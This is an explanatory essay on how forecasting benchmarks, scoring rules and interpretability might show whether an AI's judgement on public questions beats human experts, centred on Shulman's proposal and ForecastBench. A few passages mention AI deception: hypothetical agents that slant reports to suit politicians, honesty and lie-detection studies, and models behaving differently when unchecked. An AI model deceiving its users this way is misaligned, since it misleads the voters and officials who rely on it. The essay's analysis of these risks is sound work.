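# Showing that an AI's judgement on public questions is reliably better than ours: what evaluations and interpretability can establish

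## The proposal and the problem it answers

A public question is one that bears on collective decisions and that people disagree about, such as whether a policy would work. Many public questions, such as how much closing schools would slow an epidemic or how much money a new tax would raise, have factual answers. But the evidence seldom settles them by the time a decision is made. People then depend on judgement, the ability to reach well-founded probabilities or conclusions when the evidence leaves room for doubt, and they disagree about whose judgement deserves trust.

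Several writers have proposed that artificial intelligence could supply judgement that rival parties would accept. The fullest version comes from Carl Shulman, who researches the consequences of advanced AI. He set it out in an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, published in July 2024 as *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)*. Plato raised the underlying problem long before AI when he asked how someone who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

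### Paying for vaccines before the trials end

Shulman's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020 governments had to decide whether to pay for mass production of vaccines before trials had shown that the vaccines worked. The United States paid for this through a programme called Operation Warp Speed, which Shulman considers large by historical standards but still far too small. By his own estimates, offered in conversation, spending at least ten times more would have been worth it, and European governments that haggled over the price lost 10 or 100 dollars for every dollar they saved.

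He also attributes the hesitation to fear of blame. An official who pays for a vaccine that turns out to be useless has visibly wasted public money, but if the official waits and people die, few will blame the delay. A cautious official therefore fears wasting the money more than waiting too long, even when waiting would do the country much more harm.

The decision to pay early contains at least three separate questions:

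- A forecast: when will regulators approve a vaccine?
- A causal claim: would more money bring doses sooner?
- A value judgement: what is a month's delay worth?

Two people who disagree about the policy may disagree about any of these questions without noticing which. The questions also differ in how anyone could check an answer. The approval date becomes known on the day itself. We can't observe what more money would have done, because a government either spends it or does not, so we have to infer the effect from other countries, other vaccines or knowledge of how factories work. The worth of a month depends partly on facts, such as the number of deaths and the output lost to lockdowns, but no later event will reveal how much tax money a society should give up to prevent a death. Shulman's verdict that the spending was worth it rests on answers to all three questions. An advisor with a superb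 record on approval dates would have earned some trust on the forecast, less on the causal claim, and hardly any on the value judgement.

### Choosing between experts

A minister facing the vaccine decision will hear from experts who contradict one another. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) called this the novice/2-experts problem. A scientist can evaluate a colleague by comparing the colleague's claims with her own views of the subject, but a novice either has no such views or has too little confidence in them to do this. The philosopher John Hardwig had concluded that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman thought this too pessimistic and examined five kinds of evidence that a novice might have.

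Goldman starts with the arguments that the two experts give. Most of their premises are what he calls esoteric, meaning that the novice can't establish whether they are true or judge how well they support the conclusion. But the novice can observe the course of the debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, that is some sign that the first knows more, though a weak one, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are.

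A second kind of evidence is the number of other experts on each side. Here Goldman's answer is more surprising, and it matters for any plan that relies on several AI systems agreeing. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. The weight of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis H is true, divided by how probable it is if H is false. Write X for "the first expert endorses H" and Y for "the second expert endorses H". The two endorsements together have the ratio

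$$\frac{P(X \mid H)\; P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)\; P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose the first expert endorses true hypotheses 80% of the time and false ones 40% of the time. Her endorsement has a ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds on H. If the second expert copies her, both terms containing Y equal 1 and the ratio stays at 2. The same is true if he follows her only sometimes, provided he is equally likely to do so whether she is right or wrong. His agreement adds support for H only if he is more likely to follow her when she is right. If he were as accurate as she is and judged independently, the ratio would rise to 4. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, grants that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but he disputes the general principle and argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption.

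Goldman's third kind of evidence, credentials and the ratings of other experts, has the same weakness, because a certifying body mostly certifies people who agree with it on the fundamentals. His fourth kind is evidence of experts' interests and biases. In a comparison he cites of research reports on new cancer drugs, 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can often find out who paid for a study, but will find it much harder to detect a bias that a whole field shares.

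Goldman thinks the last kind, the track record, may be the best. He argues that novices can use it even if they lack the expertise to check an expert's answers when they are given, because a statement can be inaccessible to laypeople at one time and obvious to them later. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to see the answer. If someone is repeatedly right about such things in advance, a novice can infer that they must have some method others lack, without understanding the method. Luck is a poor explanation when there are countless possible answers, as when engineers choose the steps that will land a spacecraft on the moon. Experts who have proved themselves in this way can then vouch for others.

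A juror cannot look up how accurate two expert witnesses have been in the past, and on public questions such records mostly do not exist. Wiblin says that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for studying forecasting, has long wanted to score pundits' past predictions in bulk, but that this has taken too much labour. People's interests also make it harder to tell how likely a claim is. Shulman gives the example of a claim whose most reasonable probability is 70%. People whom the claim suits come to reason and talk as if it were certain, and their opponents as if it were false, so a bystander has no simple way to work out the 70%.

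### Language models and how researchers study them

The AI systems in these proposals are mostly language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A language model takes in text and computes probabilities for what comes next, using a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, developers run huge amounts of text through the network, compare its predictions with the words that actually follow, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The training text ends at some date, and without further updates the weights contain no record of later events. Developers then usually add a second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others, such as those that human raters prefer or that turn out to be correct. Nobody writes down the rules the finished model uses to reach an answer.

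Researchers therefore study models in two ways. An evaluation tests a model's behaviour under set conditions and scores it by a rule. For example, *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compares techniques for making models honest across a range of settings in which models produce statements that they themselves treat as false. The techniques that worked best were extra training on general anti-deception material and prompts that encourage honesty. Interpretability examines a model's internal computations as well as its outputs. A researcher might record the numbers that pass through the network while it processes a sentence, and try to work out what the patterns in them represent.

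### Shulman's proposal

The plan begins with training a model to predict accurately. If the model's training text stops in 2021, developers can ask it about events in 2022 and score the answers. They can also let the model do research, write code or reason at length, and use reinforcement learning to reward the procedures that lead to accurate forecasts. Shulman argues that this training is limited by the number of independent cases. Predicting what happens to a million different workers next year provides close to a million separate lessons, but the world economy has had only one history. Once a model has learned through its rewards that there was a recession in 2008, it has also learned a good deal about unemployment and health in the years after, so its scores on questions about those years no longer measure foresight. He would therefore build up the model's skill where independent cases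 are plentiful, and use the large historical questions mainly to check that the skill carries over.

An AI that predicts well may still not report honestly what it knows. The essay *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* describes hypothetical AI agents that have superhuman knowledge of whether to abolish the minimum wage but give politicians reports that fit the ideology of the day. Shulman proposes using interpretability to address this problem. He reasons that a network that predicts well must contain concepts for what is actually happening in the world, because those concepts are useful for prediction. If researchers can find them, they can read the answer from them instead of trusting what the model writes. The argument makes it plausible that such concepts exist, but it doesn't show that anyone can find them and tell them apart from, say, a concept of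 what most people believe.

Next, computer scientists on the political left and right repeat the work. Each side takes an existing model or trains its own, aiming for predictive accuracy, and applies the same interpretability methods. Shulman expects their systems to give the same answer. He compares this to geology, where scientists from all the world's religions agree on when the dinosaurs lived and accept plate tectonics, even though their religions have incompatible creation stories. By Goldman's arithmetic, agreement between the rival systems is evidence only to the extent that they would not also share their errors, which is a demanding condition for models that learn from much the same text.

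The shared answer then becomes a Schelling point, an option people converge on without negotiating because each expects the others to choose it. This matters most for people with little time. A political dispute may involve a hundred small decisions about how to read the evidence, and someone who tilts each of them slightly can end up far from the truth. Casual voters and most politicians don't have time to read a full account of the tilting, but they can quickly grasp that everyone's truth-tracking system gives the same result. A newspaper could report that one party claims X, that the other denies it, and that the AI systems' answer is X. Anyone who lied about the systems' output could be refuted as easily as someone who made an error in arithmetic.

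Shulman thinks all this will be fairly easy once the technology is mature but hard at the start, when some of the most important decisions will have to be made. One company or state may be well ahead and may refuse to hand over its model's weights, because its bargaining power comes from them. Voters couldn't interpret the weights anyway. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, adds the danger of "truth-washing": many groups will have reasons to say that their AI is truthful, and outsiders may be unable to tell which of them are right. Outsiders would then face the same problem with AI developers that Goldman describes with experts.

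### Why an AI's judgement may be easier to test than a person's

Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), gives reasons to think that the problem is nonetheless easier to solve for AI than for humans. People might become far more confident that an AI aims at the truth than they can be that a human does, although he notes that this may need significant progress in making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. AI would also make careful investigation much easier, so society could gather overwhelming evidence on questions where it now has little. His most distinctive reason is that developers can control what an AI has seen, so they can test systematically whether it infers the right answers to questions whose answers it hasn't been shown.

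Researchers can test how well a model forecasts past events if its training data stops before those events. They can hold back a set of questions, score one way of reasoning on them, then try another on the same questions. This isn't possible with a human expert, because an economist who remembers 2008 cannot forget it to show that she would have seen it coming. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden imagines capable models that have seen no data from the last 3, 30 or even 300 years, which would let researchers experiment with long-range forecasting. In the vaccine case, researchers could ask a model with no text from after early 2020 when a vaccine would be approved, and compare many methods of answering against the actual approval date.

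The control is hard to achieve because someone has to establish when each piece of text was written, and websites revise old articles in ways that reveal later events. Finnveden mentions a team of forecasting researchers who restricted their system to a small number of sites with reliable dates, which cut it off from most of the web. For the longest spans there is too little old text, so developers would have to generate artificial text, probably with modern models, and keep modern knowledge out of it. Finnveden credits Shulman with many of these ideas, so their agreement provides little additional evidence.

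An organisation able to develop AI itself could check the results by repeating the main experiments or even a whole training run. A person without the time or the background would have to rely on track records, or on the endorsement of someone they already trust. Such people would still be novices in Goldman's sense, but the track records would be of higher quality, and someone from their own side would be more likely to have checked them.

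Some philosophers think the opacity of AI systems rules out this kind of trust. Inkeri Koskinen argues that science depends on trust between people who can answer for their methods, and that nobody can answer for a system whose workings they cannot see. Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that human minds are opaque too. A radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan can point to the plaques, cite her training and mention her past accuracy, but nobody, including her, can be sure which features actually led to her diagnosis. If opacity ruled out trust, it would rule out trust in scientists too. Peters wants more than a good record. He also wants developers to monitor their systems and use several methods to test whether the explanations offered for an output identify its real causes. His reply defeats the demand for full transparency, but scientists and developers still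 have to decide case by case how much testing is enough in its place.

### Wiblin's objections

One of the doubts Wiblin raises in his interview with Shulman is that some things are unknowable, however clever the advisor, at least until somebody runs experiments that an AI could not run. Shulman answers that people already differ in how well they forecast and how well they understand particular subjects, so skill makes a difference. People also know more about disease and the economy than they did 200 years ago, and AI would multiply the effort that goes into such questions by many orders of magnitude. This shows that there is room for improvement, but not how much there is on any given question. Shulman expects macroeconomics to remain hard. He thinks a brilliant reasoner would beat today's forecasters by a lot, but would learn far less than it could from observing billions of planets with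 different economies.

Wiblin also doubts that people will listen, since many ignore good sources now. Shulman replies that much of the benefit does not depend on general agreement. A president could consult an AI that political allies had built or audited, and act on its advice. He thinks that if even 5% of voters took such advice seriously and switched sides because of it, the effect could be enormous. Ozzie Gooen, who builds tools for forecasting and decision analysis, favours such systems but is less hopeful about the pace. In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* he observes that Tetlock's research produced forecasting methods much better than ordinary punditry, but that they remain a niche interest. He thinks bad decisions come more often from conflicts of interest and ideological stubbornness than from a lack of intelligence, and that someone was often already recommending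 the right course. Finnveden suggests acting early, while nobody knows which side of a given controversy the AI systems will favour and each side can agree to give a method weight. Once the answers are out, those who dislike them have a motive to deny that the method works.

The hardest of Wiblin's objections is that politics is about power. In 2020 President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election, and his opponents were less keen on speed. Wiblin asks whether they would have turned to their own advisors for ways to slow the vaccine down. Shulman answers that sabotage helps a party only when the public blames the wrong people for the result. Voters with good advisors could tell how much damage came from a hurricane and how much from a poor response, and could ask which party would leave them better off in four years. Obstruction would then lose votes. But this works only if enough voters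 already trust an advisor to judge cause and blame during a campaign in which one side has every reason to call that advisor biased.

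## What would have to be shown

Voters would have better grounds for trusting an AI advisor if someone had shown that its judgement is reliably superhuman across domains. Anyone who wants to test that claim has to start by defining its parts, because each can fail on its own. An AI might beat most people and still lose to the best forecasters. It might know a great deal but estimate probabilities poorly when it is uncertain. It might do well on average but occasionally make a disastrous error, or do well on economics and badly on epidemics.

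### Superhuman compared with whom

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) quotes two definitions of superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as any intellect that greatly exceeds people "in virtually all domains of interest". Morris and colleagues require an AI to outperform "100% of humans" on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Both compare the AI with people in general, but governments seldom rely on one person's judgement. An AI could outdo every individual and still give worse advice than a well-run institution.

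The average person's judgement is the easiest standard for an AI to beat. Beating it matters to a voter who would otherwise decide alone, but means little to a minister with a scientific staff.

For the minister, a domain expert is a more useful comparison. But the decision to pay early for COVID-19 vaccines drew on virology, manufacturing and public finance, and hardly any expert covers all three. Researchers also have to choose the experts, which brings back Goldman's problem of telling good experts from bad ones. If they choose weak experts, the AI will look better than it is.

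Another option is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people selected for exceptional records in scored forecasting tournaments. If five of them give 55%, 60%, 70%, 75% and 95%, the median is 70%, and it would still be 70% if the highest forecast were 76%. Errors in opposite directions tend to cancel, so the median is usually more accurate than most members of the group. ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores AI systems and people on the same forecasting questions, uses this median for comparison. But superforecasters earn their records on questions with clear answers that arrive fairly soon, so beating them shows superiority only on questions of that kind.

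The most demanding comparison is with the best human institution using AI tools, such as a central bank whose economists have confidential data, weeks to work and access to the same AI. These economists could copy the AI's answers, so the AI alone can outperform them only if their changes make its answers worse. Researchers could test this by recording the AI's probability, then the economists' revision, and scoring both. As long as the revisions improve the score, the bank has a good reason to keep its economists.

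The right comparison depends on how the AI will be used. In Shulman's proposal, the AI's answer becomes a common reference point in political disputes, so the AI should at least match the superforecaster median. Otherwise its opponents could point to a better source. A government that wanted to act on the AI's advice without human review would need evidence that the AI performs better than the institution does when it uses AI tools. Many evaluations include no human comparison. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models, meaning sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and found that only 32.4% compared the models with a human baseline.

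### Scoring judgement

The standard way to score probabilities is the Brier score. For each question, evaluators square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. They then average the squares over all the questions, and a lower average is better.

Suppose that in the summer of 2020 two advisors estimated the chance that the American regulator would authorise a COVID-19 vaccine before the end of the year. The first said 70% and the second said 40%. The regulator authorised a vaccine in December, so the outcome counts as 1. The first advisor scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and the second scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If the regulator had not authorised a vaccine, they would have scored 0.49 and 0.16. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

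Squaring the gap has a useful consequence. If an event's true probability is *p* and an advisor reports *q*, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the same whatever the advisor reports. The other term is a penalty for reporting anything except *p*, so an advisor can't improve its average score by exaggerating or hedging. A report that is ten percentage points off worsens the score by 0.01 on average.

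A good Brier score requires both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given 70% happen 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Researchers often measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

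Imagine three forecasters who answer the same 100 questions, half of which come true:

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Brier score | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% for every question | 0.25 | exact | 0.50 |
| Ben | 80% for 50 questions, of which 40 come true; 20% for the other 50, of which 10 come true | 0.16 | exact | 0.80 |
| Cara | 99% and 1% for the same two groups as Ben | 0.196 | 19 points too extreme | 0.80 |

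Ann is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless to a minister because they contain no information about which events will happen, and no correction can add it. Cara tells likely events from unlikely ones as well as Ben does, and scores worse than him only because she is overconfident. A minister who knows her record can correct for this by reading her 99% as 80%. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models also tend to be overconfident, though the studies it cites as evidence are from 2020 to 2023. If a model's overconfidence is stable, users could correct for it given a long enough record.

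Knowledge benchmarks don't measure any of this. They consist of questions with settled answers, such as items from a medical licensing exam. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching at least in part, and 40.7% used nothing else. Under exact matching, a model gets the same mark for a correct answer whether it would have assigned that answer a probability of 51% or 99%. It gets no marks for recognising that the evidence leaves a question open, as it usually does on public questions. The answers are also already known, so the training text may contain them. When researchers wrote new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, models did significantly worse on them than on the originals.

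Some researchers doubt that language models exercise judgement at all. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe text generation as a random walk from one likely word to the next. They argue that nothing in this process separates a true continuation from a false one. On their view, a model's answer can resemble a considered human judgement even though the model has produced plausible wording without weighing the evidence.

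The sceptics' argument is a good reason not to grade advisors by whether their reasoning sounds right. It has less force against a scored record on events that had not yet happened when the model answered. Marchal and colleagues hold that a system can give justified answers without understanding truth, provided that it tracks the truth reliably, a view they link to Goldman's work. The sceptics' argument does give reason to think that reliable tracking might fail on questions where the usual way of writing about a subject is misleading, so evaluators should include plenty of those questions.

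### How many questions reliability takes

A reliable advisor keeps its advantage over many questions and seldom makes a serious error. Evaluators have to test these two things separately, because a good average score can hide serious errors. If an advisor assigned 100% probability to a false claim once in every 200 questions, those errors would add only 0.005 to its Brier score, and it could easily make up for that with slightly better forecasts on the other questions.

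Start with the average. Suppose that an AI and a group of superforecasters answer the same questions, and that evaluators subtract the AI's score from the group's on each one. Assume, purely for illustration, that the AI's true advantage is 0.01 and that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.12, a measure of how much they vary from question to question. The number of independent questions needed is

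$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.12}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}130$$

The 1.96 means that if there were no true difference, the test would still find one 5% of the time, counting errors in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the advantage if it exists. Because the formula squares the ratio, detecting an advantage half as large would take four times as many questions, about 4,500.

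Someone has to define serious errors before they can be counted. An advisor that gives an event a 95% chance has not necessarily made a mistake if the event doesn't happen, since one in 20 such forecasts should fail. Inventing a source or overlooking published evidence that settles the matter would be a clearer mistake. Marchal and colleagues want public stakeholders, not just developers, to decide what level of error is unacceptable in areas such as medicine and law. Evaluators also need a rule for refusals, because an advisor that declines every hard question will make few errors.

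Suppose, again for illustration, that the public will accept a serious-error rate below 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of answering *n* independent questions without a serious error would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 299 questions. About 300 questions without a serious error therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the advisor makes one serious error, meeting the 1% standard takes about 475 questions instead of 300. These results hold only for questions like those in the test, and only if the advisor behaves the same way when nobody can check its answers.

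Few benchmarks include such a calculation. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and recommend that developers justify their sample sizes.

Questions about the same event aren't independent. Ten questions asked in mid-2020 about hospital admissions, school closures, unemployment and air travel over the following year all depend on the course of the pandemic. An advisor that happens to guess that course correctly will do well on all ten, so one lucky guess will look like ten successes. Shulman's remark that the world economy has had only one history describes an extreme version of this problem.

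Statisticians can estimate how much information such clusters contain. If each event gives rise to *m* questions, and the score differences within an event have a correlation of *r*, then *n* questions are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With ten questions per event and a correlation of 0.5, both invented for the example, 1,130 questions are worth about 205. Evaluators would need around 6,200 questions about 620 different events to get back to the original strength. The test for serious errors suffers in the same way. If 300 questions concern only 30 events, and the advisor either fails on everything about an event or on nothing, a clean record rules out only error rates above about 10%.

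Testing each domain separately multiplies the number of questions needed. For ten domains, the illustrative figures come to 11,300 independent questions to test for the average advantage and 30,000 to test for a serious-error rate below 0.1%. Even 11,300 is too few to reliably show an advantage in every domain. An AI that truly had the advantage in all ten would have an 80% chance of passing each test, but if the results were independent, it would have only an 11% chance of passing all ten (0.8¹⁰). Raising that chance to 80% would take about 2,270 questions per domain, or 22,700 in total. Some domains don't have that many independent questions. The United States elects a president once every four years, for example, and a thousand questions about one election aren't independent, because they mostly concern the same event.

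### From one domain to another

Evaluators could use fewer questions if an AI's performance in one domain predicted its performance in the others. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) studied how far this works in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences, or recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five human raters. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale.

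The 15 models in the study had uneven abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, but models trained to reason step by step, even fairly small ones, did better at logic and at questions about what people believe or intend. A single overall score would have hidden these differences. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, which later models have overtaken, so the results describe the AI of 2024.

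Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict, from a question's demands, whether a model would answer it correctly. On the discrimination measure used in the table above, their predictions averaged 0.84 for questions from tasks like those used to train the predictor, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. For o1 the figure fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Predicting from a model's average accuracy alone would score only 0.5, because it assigns every question the same chance of success. A minister who knows only an AI advisor's average score therefore can't tell which of its answers to doubt.

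These results suggest that a record in tested domains partly carries over to new ones. The researchers attribute the decline to gaps in the range of questions and a shortage of very hard ones, so a broader set might reduce it. But all their questions had known answers, so the results don't show how well the method would predict performance on a disputed causal claim, such as whether more money would have brought vaccines sooner.

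Even within one domain, a test may not measure the ability it is named for. Construct validity is the degree to which it does. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two classic checks. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity).

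Most of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. About one in eight benchmarks drew its questions solely from data that happened to be available. The reviewers give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good result on it doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers. Forecasting tests carry a similar risk, because their organisers favour questions that will have a clear answer by a set date. The review covered only leading academic conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

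Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both checks to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and compared how the models ranked on the rest. Two reasoning benchmarks ranked the models about as similarly as a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did. Rankings also tended to be more similar between two benchmarks that scored answers in the same way than between two that were meant to measure the same thing.

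One of their examples is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than they matched rankings on other bias benchmarks. A benchmark with "judgement" in its title could likewise measure knowledge or skill at multiple choice instead.

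Knowledge and reasoning scores may also look alike because one dominant general ability drives performance on many benchmarks. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their analysis doesn't remove that ability's influence. If so, the AI that knows and reasons best is probably also the best forecaster among AIs. That would help someone choose between two AI advisors, but it wouldn't show that either is superhuman. All 53 models could rank in the same order on knowledge and on forecasting, and all could beat the experts on knowledge while losing to the superforecasters on forecasting. Showing that an AI has better judgement than people requires comparing them directly on questions that call for judgement.

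### A theorem about accuracy and trust

No number of test questions could justify the claim that an advisor is always right and also matches people on every problem. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that, under strict definitions, no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning. A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it has at least some chance of solving any problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

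The proof adapts the arguments by which Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing established the limits of mathematics and computation. Take an AI system A whose task is to decide whether a computer program is certain to stop eventually. To keep things simple, suppose that A always finishes its work and gives the same answer each time. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, here called G, that works as follows:

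1. G runs A on G's own code.
2. If A answers that G always stops, G enters an endless loop.
3. If A gives any other answer, G stops.

If A answered that G always stops, G would run forever and the answer would be false. An accurate A can't give that answer, so G goes to step 3 and always stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can use this argument to prove that G always stops, and so solve a problem that A can't.

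The proof assumes that we trust the system A, because someone who suspected that A might wrongly answer "always stops" couldn't be sure what the program G would do. Retraining A to handle G doesn't help, because the retrained system has its own version of G. The result also applies to planning problems and to finding paths through networks.

The theorem does not apply to claims about average accuracy. Someone who has watched an advisor answer 3,000 questions without a serious error has good evidence that such errors are rare, but the proof assumes that A makes no errors at all, including on G. Failing to solve G would also have little effect on A's average score. If G were one of 3,000 test questions and evaluators scored "don't know" as 50%, it would add less than 0.0001 to A's Brier score. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their result as worst-case and accept that an accurate, trusted system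 could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

They also prove a version for systems that give probabilities. When the system answers, the probability it gives that a program will stop must be within 25 percentage points of the true probability. They construct a program that stops at least 99% of the time, but the system must always abstain on it. The 25-point limit applies to each program separately, whereas calibration in forecasting applies to groups of questions. An advisor's 70% forecasts can be well calibrated as a group even if half of the events had a 50% chance and the other half had a 90% chance.

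## How AI forecasters compare with the best human forecasters

Philip Tetlock scored the predictions of political experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) cites the book for the finding that even experienced experts often do no better than chance.

Later tournaments identified people who do much better, known as superforecasters. Barbara Mellers and colleagues studied them in a 2015 paper and, according to the Hindustan Times, found that they could tell events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

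### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark described by Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024). Every two weeks an automated system releases new questions, and AI developers have 24 hours to submit probabilities. The questions are about future events, so no model can have learned the outcomes in training. In current rounds, half of the questions come from datasets and half from markets.

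The system produces dataset questions by filling in templates with data from public databases of conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia pages. One question is whether the number of protests in Niger will be at least 10% higher than the current month's figure. Forecasters give up to eight probabilities per question, for dates from a week to ten years away. When a date arrives, the system checks the database and calculates the Brier score.

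Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people bet on events or forecast them. Forecasters see each question with the crowd's probability (the price, on a betting market) from ten days before the deadline. Until the outcome is known, the system scores a forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's latest probability. Once the question is settled, it uses the squared distance from the outcome instead. A forecast of 30% scores 0.01 while the crowd is at 40%, but 0.49 if the event then happens.

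For the human baseline, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters answered questions from a set of 200 in July 2024. The superforecasters had nine days. Each started by working alone on 20 questions, and about halfway through the nine days they could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Each question received an average of about eight forecasts from superforecasters, and the organisers used the median.

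The superforecasters clearly did best, with a Brier score of 0.096 (95% interval 0.076 to 0.116). The public scored 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 (0.099 to 0.146). The superforecasters' and Claude's intervals overlap, but both answered the same questions, so Karger and colleagues could compare them question by question. If the two were equally good, a gap this large would appear less than 0.1% of the time. Claude had seen the market prices, and the best model without them scored 0.136.

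AI systems have since answered new questions, while the superforecasters' answers date from 2024. To compare the two, the organisers adjust for difficulty. On market questions they subtract the Brier score that the market price itself earned, so a negative result means that the forecaster beat the market. They then convert this margin, *d*, to an index:

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{C + d}\right)$$

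*C* is the market price's average Brier score across all market questions. On this index, 100 is a perfect score and 50 is equivalent to an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

### The July 2026 finding of parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top AI system came from Cassi AI. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap like the observed one 41% of the time. The corresponding figures were 16% and 15% for two entries from xAI and 14% for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to rule out equal accuracy.

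The comparison with superforecasters could easily miss a difference big enough to matter, so failing to find one does not show that there is none. In the earlier illustrative calculation, detecting a true advantage of 0.01 took about 1,130 independent questions. The superforecasters' record contains 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset forecasts, many of which differ only in their dates. The overall score gives the two kinds equal weight, so it depends heavily on the 57 market questions.

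On market questions Cassi ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers this important because market questions often concern one-off events, whereas dataset questions favour systems that can look up a lot of past data. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of the benchmark's public data, gives the scores as of 11 August:

| Forecaster | Margin over the market's Brier score | 95% interval | Index |
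|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi, May 2026 version | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 75.6 |
| Anyone copying the price shown | about +0.0076 | not given | 70.9 |

Cassi leads the superforecasters by 0.0047, about a seventh of the width of either interval. The institute says its results fit parity better than AI superiority.

The evidence is broader on dataset questions, the only kind the preliminary leaderboard covers. In July, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard. But preliminary rankings can reverse. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) notes that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters in March and only one was still there in April.

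### Is the human baseline out of date?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the AI systems are being compared with predictions from a single point in time. Its *Not So Fast* says that superforecasters in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, although discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. The company also cites randomised research in which teams did better than individuals.

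The description is only partly right, since the superforecasters could see and discuss each other's forecasts for about half of the nine days. However, they answered once, by a deadline, and didn't revise their answers as news came in over the following months. The baseline therefore measures a decent human process, but probably not the best one. In another respect, the baseline favours people. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a human crowd, which benefits from averaging. This objection applies less to Cassi, whose system combines several models.

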